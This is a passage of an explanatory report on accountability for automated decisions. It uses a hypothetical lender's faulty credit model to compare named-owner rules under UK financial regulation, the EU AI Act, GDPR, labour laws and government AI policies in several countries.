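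Two general standards are also in wide use. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes how to manage AI across an organisation, and outside auditors can certify compliance. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities and communicate them internally. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. Its "Govern" function covers keeping an inventory of AI systems, documenting roles, and making executives responsible for decisions about AI risk. Both are sensible starting points, because a lender that followed either would have to discuss who is responsible for what, which leads to a register. But the lender could satisfy both by making an executive responsible for "AI risk", without settling who answers for credit-limit cuts.

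### Four governments and what the public can see

Governments have gone further than most companies in writing these rules down. Canada, Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom identify the responsible official in different ways, and someone affected by a decision could not always find out who that official is.

| Scheme | Whom it identifies | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A post, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme | The post, in the directive, and the results of the impact assessment |
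| Australia, policy for the responsible use of AI | A person, by name and email address, for each use case in scope | A general statement of the agency's approach to AI |
| United States, M-25-21 | A person, who signs to accept the risk of a high-impact use | The agency and bureau, a contact address, and summaries of waivers |
| United Kingdom, algorithmic transparency records | Usually a post, as the "senior responsible owner" | The post, in the published record for each tool |

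Canada attaches responsibility to the programme that uses the system. Before its latest amendment, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* made the programme's assistant deputy minister responsible, "or any other person named by the Deputy Head" (the department's top civil servant). The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed narrowing "any other person" to "any other senior official" and requiring the responsible official to approve the impact assessment as well as complete and publish it. The government amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

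Higher impact levels can require approval from more senior people. Osler, a Canadian law firm, lists approval by the deputy head or the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, among the requirements that may apply, depending on the level. In the directive's original form, the deputy head approved systems at level three and the Treasury Board approved those at level four, while the two lower levels needed no such approval. This matches seniority to harm well, but somebody still has to monitor a system after it is approved and starts work.

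Australia comes closest to the lender's register. The current version of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers most federal departments and agencies. Each agency has one or more accountable officials for the policy as a whole and an accountable owner for each use case in scope. The agency must record the owner's name and email address in an internal register, which it sends to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The owner has to assess the system's impact, monitor it and keep records, but the standard does not list any power to stop it. The public gets a transparency statement, which APS Academy, the civil service's training body, describes as a document on the agency's approach to AI. The statement may not tell a person who lost a payment because of an automated decision whom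 to contact.

The American rule is the clearest about what an individual must do. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, someone must sign the impact assessment to accept the risk. But the inventory that agencies publish records only whether an assessment exists and has no field for the signer's name. Agencies may also replace the contact address in the public version with a general one for enquiries. They must publish a summary of every waiver, but if an agency has withheld the use itself from the public, the summary may give only the number of waived requirements.

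Chief AI Officers decide when to waive a safeguard, but they are also expected to promote AI. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". There is little sign so far that they grant waivers freely. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review, and FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with a waiver in use. However, an agency does not need a waiver if it can reclassify a system as not high-impact.

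British departments publish a record for each algorithmic tool in scope, listing its purpose, the team that runs it and a senior responsible owner, normally by job title. The record does not show whether the owner can halt the tool. For someone who wants to complain, a current job title in a public record is more useful than a name in an internal register. Agencies have a fair reason to withhold names, since an official who handles benefit refusals could face harassment. A job title is enough if letters to the post-holder get an answer and a court or ombudsman can find out who held the post when the decision was made.

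### When a vendor supplies the model

Many owners answer for a model they did not build and cannot inspect. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold their code, data and methods, but still expects a bank to validate the product, monitor it and compare its results with actual outcomes. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly holds an organisation that buys a system primarily responsible for being able to explain the system's decisions to the people affected. If the system can't provide an explanation, the buyer may need a second model to help produce one. The ICO's guidance, *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, is under review after a change in the law.

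Hanley still has a good deal of control. She can decide which applications go to the vendor's model and which go straight to a reviewer. The policy owner can set the score that leads to a proposed decline, and the lender can adjust the model's output where it knows the model is wrong. Hanley can also stop using the model. She can't retrain it, and she may not know that it has changed until its results change.

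She can also test the model from outside. OMB tells agencies without access to a model's code to query the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. The lender could write 50 fictitious applications from people with two jobs and submit each one with and without the second salary. If the scores in every pair are identical, the model has stopped counting second salaries. Running this test weekly would have exposed the fault in March, before several hundred people got the wrong letter. The lender should run the test itself and keep the applications secret, because a vendor that had them could train the model to pass, a risk OMB warns agencies to guard against.

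The lender needs a contract that gives it notice of every update, permission to run tests, the option of staying on the previous version while it runs them, and records of past scores. These terms are far easier to get before signing than after a fault. If the contract contains none of them, Hanley should refuse to be accountable for the declines until someone renegotiates it, and the executive who signed it should be accountable until then.

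## What happens when financial regulators make senior managers personally answerable?

So far Ruth Hanley has answered only to her employer's risk committee, which might go easy on her. If the lender is a British bank, a regulator may also question her, and it can fine her or end her career in finance. This power comes from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which took effect in 2016, after regulators had managed to punish very few senior bankers for the financial crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The PRA oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and the FCA oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

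Both regulators say the regime already covers the people who run AI systems, although Parliament did not write it with AI in mind.

### Approval, responsibilities and reasonable steps

The regulators keep a list of senior management functions, such as chief executive, chief finance and chief operations. A firm normally needs a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to one of them. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will answer for, and the firm must send a new one after any significant change. A bank must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires. This is a firmer duty about handovers than exists at the American and Australian agencies that only report when the named person changes. Every year, the firm itself certifies that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit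 for their jobs.

Hanley could be in either group. In a small bank, the head of personal lending might be a senior manager. In a large one, she would more likely report to a senior manager, perhaps the head of retail banking, and the regulator would question that person first. In that case, the bank's register should give both names.

If Hanley is a senior manager, she has a "duty of responsibility" under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To punish her for breaching it, a regulator must prove that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that she was responsible for managing the activity concerned, and that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position to prevent or end the bank's breach. Parliament's first version of the law, passed in 2013, would instead have required the manager to show that she had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament replaced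 it in 2016, before it took effect.

The burden of proof could well decide a case about a model. Even if the regulator has established that the bank broke its rules when the March update dropped second salaries, it still has to show what Hanley should have done. The FCA's guidance is to compare her with a competent manager in the same post at the time, without hindsight. If she sent the model paired test applications every week and counted complaints by cause, she could have missed the fault for a few days and still have a good defence. If she never asked who was being turned down, the regulator could probably prove that from the bank's own records.

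The regulators can also use their conduct rules, which require senior managers to take reasonable steps to control their part of the business, ensure it complies with regulation and oversee anyone they delegate to. An article on senior managers and AI by Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that managers must also "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies. The regulators can fine managers, criticise them publicly or ban them from such work. These powers make the regulators a much stronger forum than the investors who wrote to technology companies and often got no reply.

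### A failed IT migration at TSB

The nearest precedent for a case about AI is an IT failure that did not involve AI. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved their records to a new platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform immediately began to fail. Many customers could not use online banking, branches also had problems, and TSB did not return to normal until December.

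SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, ran the new platform and relied on many subcontractors. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was the senior manager responsible for the bank's supervision of that arrangement. In April 2023 the PRA fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. It found that he had not made sure that TSB kept reassessing SABIS's ability to do the job or had enough assurance that SABIS was ready. SABIS had confirmed its readiness in writing, but some of its statements about its subcontractors described work they still expected to finish, and Abarca did not look into this closely enough.

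The two regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022, about 600 times Abarca's fine, and the bank also paid customers £32.7 million in redress. The ratio is a poor measure of blame, because the regulator calculates an individual's fine from that person's income. Abarca also has a public finding against him, which may harm him more than the fine did.

The PRA only had to show that Abarca had accepted an assurance he should have tested, not that he had written faulty code or could have found the fault himself. The same reasoning applies to the lender's vendor. If the vendor tells Hanley that the March update "will be fully tested before release", she has learned only what the vendor intends to do. She still needs to see the test results or run her own test.

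The precedent has other weaknesses. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal examined the PRA's view of what was reasonable. A migration also has a launch date, and somebody has to decide beforehand whether the system is ready. TSB's customers noticed the failure within hours, whereas a credit model can deteriorate over months while each rejected applicant assumes the bank had a good reason. A case against Hanley would therefore depend mostly on how she monitored the model after launch.

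### The business head or the chief operations officer

It was fairly easy to see that Abarca was responsible, since the failure was in the technology and he was in charge of it. With a lending model, it is harder to say which senior manager should answer. In a 2022 paper, the regulators asked firms whether it would help to create a new responsibility for AI that each firm must give to one senior manager. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), which summarises the 54 responses to that paper, reports that most respondents who answered this question opposed the idea.

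Several respondents said that a firm has too many uses of AI for one person to oversee, or that existing responsibilities already covered them. Many wanted the business areas that use AI to remain accountable for it. Others objected that the rule would single out one technology. Two respondents thought it would overburden the chief operations officer, who would most likely get the job. The minority in favour replied that one accountable manager would have a real incentive to oversee AI properly, and two respondents added that regulators would have a single person to contact.

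The document records opinions and announces no decision. The regulators did not create such a responsibility afterwards, and Addleshaw Goddard reports that they have since told Parliament's Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. The firms that opposed the idea had a stake in the outcome, since their own executives would have been liable. But their main argument is good, and a head of AI would also tempt the other executives to treat every AI system as someone else's problem.

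That leaves two senior managers who could be answerable for each model. TLT's *How is the FCA planning to regulate AI* explains that the senior manager with overall responsibility for an activity or business area is responsible for any use of AI in it. On that reading, the head of lending answers for the lending model. Addleshaw Goddard expects many firms to look in practice to the chief operations officer, who is normally in charge of technology. Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* adds that firms typically scatter accountability for AI, and the knowledge needed to exercise it, across technology, operations, compliance and risk.

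The chief operations officer's staff installed the March update, and it harmed Hanley's customers, so each manager could blame the other. A regulator could pursue both, but it would have to prove that each was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred. The bank could settle most of this beforehand by dividing the work between them in their statements of responsibilities.

### A question from Parliament

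In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the MPs who scrutinise financial policy, published a report on AI in financial services. According to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a technology vendor's blog post, the report quotes the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals in firms are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. The Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The Committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

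HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the complaint that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand, and the FCA's reply that it is reasonable to expect some understanding. But it is not obvious what it should mean to understand a large model. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that people from regulated firms, meeting in late 2025, discussed the traditional way of checking a model, which is to work out how its inputs lead to its outputs. They said this was no longer tenable, or no longer fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the whole system and on limiting what it can do. A senior manager could manage all of this without knowing how the model works internally.

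The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned to look at how AI could change retail finance by 2030, appeared in July and made seven recommendations. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reports that the senior managers regime will stay as it is, although the firm expects the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Committee on 13 October that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

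Six days later the FCA published its examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to be accountable for AI in their own business areas and to own its risks from the design stage. They don't need to be technical experts, but they must understand AI well enough to oversee and challenge its use. This makes the head of lending a more natural choice than the chief operations officer, although the FCA has not made it a rule.

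The poor examples are more specific. The National Law Review reports that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so nobody had a clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision when risks emerged. Some had relied on vendors' assurances without testing them, much as Abarca did. One firm had to redesign a product because the underlying model was retired and the firm had no alternative ready.

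According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA also warned that firms can come to depend on manual review, which gives them false comfort while faults in the model or its governance remain. Hanley would therefore need to know how often the reviewers disagreed with the model, and whether they were right when they did.

The examples answer the Committee's question only in part. They show a senior manager what kinds of steps the FCA wants to see and at least one kind of assurance it considers inadequate, an untested promise from a vendor, but they do not define how much is enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that they are illustrative, create no new requirements and leave each firm to judge what is proportionate. Hanley could not work out from them whether rechecking 200 declines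 a month is sufficient, or whether ten errors in those 200 is too many.

The FCA has a reasonable case for leaving this open. A check that is enough for a chatbot that gives out branch opening hours would be far too weak for a credit model, and any fixed number would tempt firms to do no more than that. Most of the firms that responded in 2023 wanted guidance on what "reasonable steps" means for AI, provided it was practical, while others feared that it would duplicate or confuse the existing rules. But the FCA could give worked examples without setting a universal number. It could describe a lender with a given volume of declines, error rate and set of checks, and explain whether its senior manager had done enough.

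Without such examples, managers may have to wait for an enforcement case. In July 2025, *AI regulation in financial services* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) predicted that such a case would arise from a breach of existing obligations, such as weak governance. More than a year later, the day after the FCA published its examples, lawyers were still making predictions. *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reported their warning that the regulator was about to use supervision and enforcement against failings it had detected at more than 200 firms.

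### What firms told the regulators

On 26 October the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance, in which 86% of respondents reported using AI. The survey covers 196 firms, but Legal 500 notes that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed it in full. The mix of firms and the questions also changed after the 2024 survey, so differences between the two surveys may not reflect real trends. The firms also vary widely in size, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten of them accounted for 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated highly material.

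Nearly all the firms (94%) have firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, and 84% have a central forum for governing AI or model risk. Most also report formal accountability arrangements, which typically make business leaders and executive management responsible for AI systems and their outputs. But "executive management" can mean a dozen people, so a firm could give that answer without having a single owner for each model.

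According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms in the 2024 survey reported having an accountable person for their AI framework, but most reported three or more accountable persons or bodies. A person accountable for the framework answers for the firm's general rules on AI, but may never have seen the figures for declined loans.

Firms understand the systems they buy much less well than those they build. In 2026, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, and only 24% did for systems from third parties. Third parties supplied 39% of all the systems, but 53% of the highly material ones. For those, 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contractual arrangements.

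That last figure is worrying given the findings against Abarca, though it may be less serious than it looks. A firm can rely on a vendor's assurance and still test the product, and the FCA objects only when the assurance goes unchallenged. But firms that understand a system poorly will find it harder to design a good test. The survey also found that controls before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards.

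Firms are more careful about letting AI act alone. Although 80% had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, most of these agents supported decisions that people made and executed. Only 2% of firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The FCA intends to work with the industry and AI laboratories to develop a framework for agents in finance.

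### Firms' own evidence and the plan to loosen the regime

It is hard to tell whether the regime has made managers more careful. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought it was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Firms are well placed to notice such a change, but they were giving the regulator their opinion of its own rules. There was also no comparable group of banks without the regime, and behaviour might have improved anyway after the crisis, as banks paid heavy fines and replaced their leaders.

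A more convincing evaluation would have looked for effects without relying on firms' own reports. For example, it might have checked whether managers stopped failing projects earlier, or whether their banks made fewer serious errors with customers.

The government now wants to lighten the regime, and shares with the regulators an aim of halving its burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) argues that a decade of experience has shown that several of the statutory requirements bring no further improvement in governance or conduct. The evidence again comes largely from firms, which, together with their trade associations, made up much of the list of 58 respondents. Firms have an obvious reason to call paperwork useless, though some of it probably is useless. Several reported that the annual certificate had become a formality.

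Under the plan, firms could appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval, but those managers would have the same obligations as the rest. The plan would also remove the certification requirement for less senior staff from statute, and the regulators could replace it with their own rules. The Treasury's list of changes does not include the duty of responsibility, so a regulator could still pursue Hanley and would have to prove the same things as now.

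The most important change for automated decisions is that the government will repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide what to require. Firms had complained about having to send updates for temporary delegations, new reporting lines and interim cover. Even these small changes matter if something fails and the regulator needs to know who was in charge that week. Some respondents suggested that firms keep internal records of the smaller changes, which would be enough if the records were dated and the regulators could demand to see them.

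Most of this requires an Act of Parliament. In April the government promised only to introduce a bill as soon as parliamentary time allowed, and the regulators planned to consult on their replacement rules after that. But on 22 April both regulators published a first set of changes under their existing powers.

### Australia and Hong Kong

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Firms must register their accountable persons, who must take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of certain financial laws. The regime differs from Britain's mainly in its penalties. Individuals who fail in these duties face no direct fine, but the regulators can disqualify them and the firm must cut their bonus. To make that possible, firms generally have to hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable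 pay for four years or more. The delay suits models whose faults emerge slowly. Peter Lindley, who answers for the lender's automatic approvals, might have left the job by the time the bad loans showed up, but the firm would still be holding part of his bonus.

Since 2017, Hong Kong's securities regulator has required the brokers and fund managers it licenses to name "managers-in-charge" for eight core functions. Information technology is one function, and key business lines are another. Each main business must have a named manager, although one person can hold more than one post. The regulator added no new liability for these managers, but it collects their names and an organisation chart so that it knows whom to pursue under existing law. The rules don't specify which manager is answerable when a trading model goes wrong, so a Hong Kong broker is no better off in that respect than Hanley's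 bank.

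## Where do AI and data protection laws require a person, and must that person be named?

The senior managers regime covers only finance. Laws on AI and data protection also apply to an employer that uses a model to sift job applications and to a delivery app that suspends a courier, but they demand much less of any individual. Some make an organisation assign a person to oversee a system, and others require a human to take part in the decision. A few require a person to be named to the state or the public, but that person is rarely the one who can stop the system. Penalties fall mostly on the company.

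### An overseer inside the organisation

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. If the lender opened a branch in Dublin, its credit model would be high-risk there, but its fraud freezes would not, because the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The Act probably wouldn't cover the rule that counts income from only one employer, because it does not treat a simple rule written by people as AI.

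The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. They must be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

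The deployer then chooses the overseers. Under Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer with four minutes for each file could reasonably claim to lack support, although the article does not specify how much time is enough.

These powers are closer to Ruth Hanley's than to a reviewer's, but the Act does not require one person to hold them all. It uses the plural "natural persons", and Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources. The lender could let its five reviewers override individual files, have an analyst watch for anomalies, and give an engineer the stop button, and could reasonably argue that it had complied. If the model then dropped second salaries, the analyst might see the pattern but be unable to stop the model. The engineer who could stop it would not have seen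 the pattern, and neither of them would answer for the declines.

A deployer must suspend a system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. This duty falls on the company, and the Act doesn't say who inside the company makes the decision. Banks can meet the separate duty to monitor a system by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, so those rules may specify who decides at a bank.

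Companies may be doing even less than the Act requires. The IAPP article reports that teams that have to show whom they assigned under Article 26(2) tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who reports to whom, but it is poor evidence that anyone on it has the training to oversee a credit model or permission to switch it off.

### Two people for a biometric match

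The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator.

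Here the Act also requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. A court could later identify and question them if it asked before the logs were deleted. Deployers have to keep logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires a longer period.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police can detain an innocent person because of a mistaken match, so this exception can remove the second verifier in some of the cases where an error does most harm. The argument for the exception is that officers sometimes have only moments to act on a match.

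### The dates after the Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards were late and some countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

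According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The lender could therefore start using its model in Dublin in November 2027 without any legal duty under these articles to assign an overseer. An update that accidentally drops second salaries would hurt hundreds of people but might not count as a significant design change. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Canada's rules for government systems similarly exclude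 many older ones.

### A human in the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, regulates individual decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 covers simple rules as well as statistical models, so an automatic decision under the one-employer rule could fall within it.

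Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid it just by having somebody sign each decision. Fabricated human involvement does not count, and whoever checks a decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered another way of avoiding the requirement, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. The agency explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that it merely supplied information while the bank made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

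The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would leave a gap in protection, because the only company able to explain the decision would not be the one that made it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court of Justice did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

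Under the ruling, a vendor that calculates a score may be making the decision in law if the lender almost always follows that score, and the vendor may then have to offer the applicant human intervention. The ruling is less clear about a model and a reviewer inside the same lender, but its reasoning suggests that a court should look at how heavily the reviewer relies on the score in practice. A lender whose reviewers confirm nearly every proposed decline would have trouble showing that the reviewers make the decisions. The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

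Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act also lets companies make more kinds of significant decision automatically than before, with tighter limits where the data is sensitive, such as health records. Companies must let people learn about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

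Under the ICO's general guidance on AI and data protection, written before the Act, a reviewer should weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The nurse's reviewer had the second payslip on the screen and may have had the authority to act on it. But the reviewer handled 120 files a day, so the lender would find it hard to argue that he or she had given the recommendation much thought.

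If the reviewer's involvement was meaningful, the decision was not solely automated, and the nurse loses the specific right to have a human look at it again. To use that right, she first has to establish that the reviewer's signature was a formality. This gives companies a perverse incentive to call their reviewers' involvement meaningful, and the lender holds the records of how long its reviewers spent on each file.

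Even if she wins the argument, the person who intervenes need not be able to change the one-employer rule.

### Suspended couriers and dismissed employees

Laws on work are more specific about which decisions need a human. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies that organise work through an app. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The company must give a worker who loses an account written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must reply within two weeks if the worker asks for a review.

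The directive also gives the courier access to a contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override its decisions, and the company may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. The AI Act's articles on oversight include no equivalent protection, although overseers who fear for their jobs have much less power in practice than they are formally given.

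California enacted a law on the same problem on 30 September 2026. It prohibits employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss workers, according to the full text on the legislation-tracking service GovBuddy (*SB 947*, 2026), and takes effect on 1 July 2027. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the law too broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

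An employer that relies "primarily" on the system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. For example, if a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer for low productivity, the human could check the data behind the recommendation, the packer's personnel file or a supervisor's evaluation. If the human concludes that the recommendation is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to dismiss the packer, but could still dismiss the packer on other grounds.

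SB 947 does not require this human to have any particular training, independence or time. "Corroborate" also describes the task poorly, because a person told to find support for a recommendation can usually find some in a long personnel file. The packer must receive written notice that a human reviewed the decision, with contact information for "a human" who can provide more details. These could be different people, and the notice need not name the reviewer.

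The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could therefore claim that the productivity score was only one of several factors, and so avoid both the corroboration and the notice. But SB 947 makes that claim riskier. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules. A British regulator pursuing Hanley could not rely on a similar shift in the burden of proof.

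Enforcement looks weaker. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision allowing workers to sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor must act instead, and can also seek punitive damages. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Many couriers are independent contractors, so the EU directive protects a group that California left out.

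### Names given to the state or the public

The AI Act makes some people's names public. Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 71* page, most of the database will be open to everyone. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* adds that the database will include the names and contact details of the people who are responsible for registering a system and have the legal authority to represent the provider or deployer.

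The European Commission's *Annex VIII* page lists what each entry must contain. A provider must include a copy of its declaration that the system conforms to the law, which, as Mishcon de Reya shows, gives the name and function of the person who signed it. A public authority must name whoever submits the entry. There is no field for the overseer under Article 26(2). A private deployer does not have to register, so if the Dublin branch used a vendor's model, the nurse could look up the vendor's signatory but nobody at the lender. The branch would have to tell her that it had used a high-risk system, but not who oversaw it.

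The Act limits personal data in the database to what is necessary. That is a fair reason to leave out individual reviewers, but a weaker one for leaving out a decision owner, because the database could list the owner by job title, as Britain's algorithmic transparency records usually do.

China requires some companies to name a responsible person, but mainly to the regulator. Under rules in force since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details of those algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The filing form includes a person responsible for algorithm security. The public can see the company's name and a summary of the algorithm, but not that person's details. The rules mainly cover online content, so a company would probably not have to file a credit model. China's data protection law also requires large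 companies to report the name of the person in charge of protecting personal information, and authorities can fine individuals directly responsible for a violation.

South Korea comes closest to requiring a public name. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring and loan screening. Operators must have a plan for managing risks, be able to explain results, and put people in charge of managing and supervising the system. The government's November 2025 draft of the implementing decree also required operators to post the supervisor's name and contact details, for instance on a website, but the final decree may differ.

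People in Korea may still find it hard to reach a publicly named person. Civil-society groups complained that the government was treating many banks, hospitals and employers as mere users of AI, which would exempt them from the operators' duties. The published name would then belong to someone at the vendor, who could fix the model but had never decided to use it on loan applicants. The government also said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

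### Reviewer or decision owner

None of these laws specifies whether the required human is a reviewer or a decision owner. The GDPR, the British Act and SB 947 deal with one decision at a time. Someone who corrects the nurse's file has satisfied her request and has no duty to check whether several hundred other people got the same letter. The Platform Work Directive goes further, but it also places the duty on the company. The company must evaluate the effects of its systems at least every two years and, where necessary, change or stop using a system that creates a high risk of discrimination.

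The AI Act has the opposite weakness. Its overseers watch a whole system and can have the power to stop it, but they don't have to account to anyone for how they used that power. Regulators question the deployer, and can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26. By Bovens's definition, the deployer is the actor, and the overseer is one of the ways it complies.

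Making the company liable helps because it can afford to compensate people and can't escape by blaming a junior employee. If a law required a named person but didn't specify what that person must control, reviewers could easily end up answering for systems they cannot stop. The lender can go further than the law requires by appointing Hanley as its overseer under the AI Act, giving her the power to stop the system, and printing her job title on every decline notice.

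| Law | Who is identified | To whom | With what powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, oversight | One or more overseers | The deployer | To override outputs and stop the system, where appropriate and proportionate |
| EU AI Act, two-person check | Two verifiers of a biometric match | The system's logs | To block action on the match |
| EU AI Act, database | The signatory or the person who registers the system | The public, with some exceptions | To represent the organisation; none over daily use |
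| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody in advance; a human intervenes on request | The person affected, who need not get a name | To change that decision |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Nobody in advance; a human intervenes on request | The person affected, who need not get a name | To change that decision, under the ICO's guidance |
| Platform Work Directive | A contact person | The worker | To discuss and clarify the facts and reasons; separate overseers can override decisions |
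| California, SB 947 | A human contact | The employee | None specified; a separate reviewer can bar the use of the output |
| China, algorithm filing | The person responsible for algorithm security | The regulator | Largely for the company to define |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and draft decree | The person who supervises the system | The public | To manage and supervise the system |

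## Does being held accountable change how people use automated advice?

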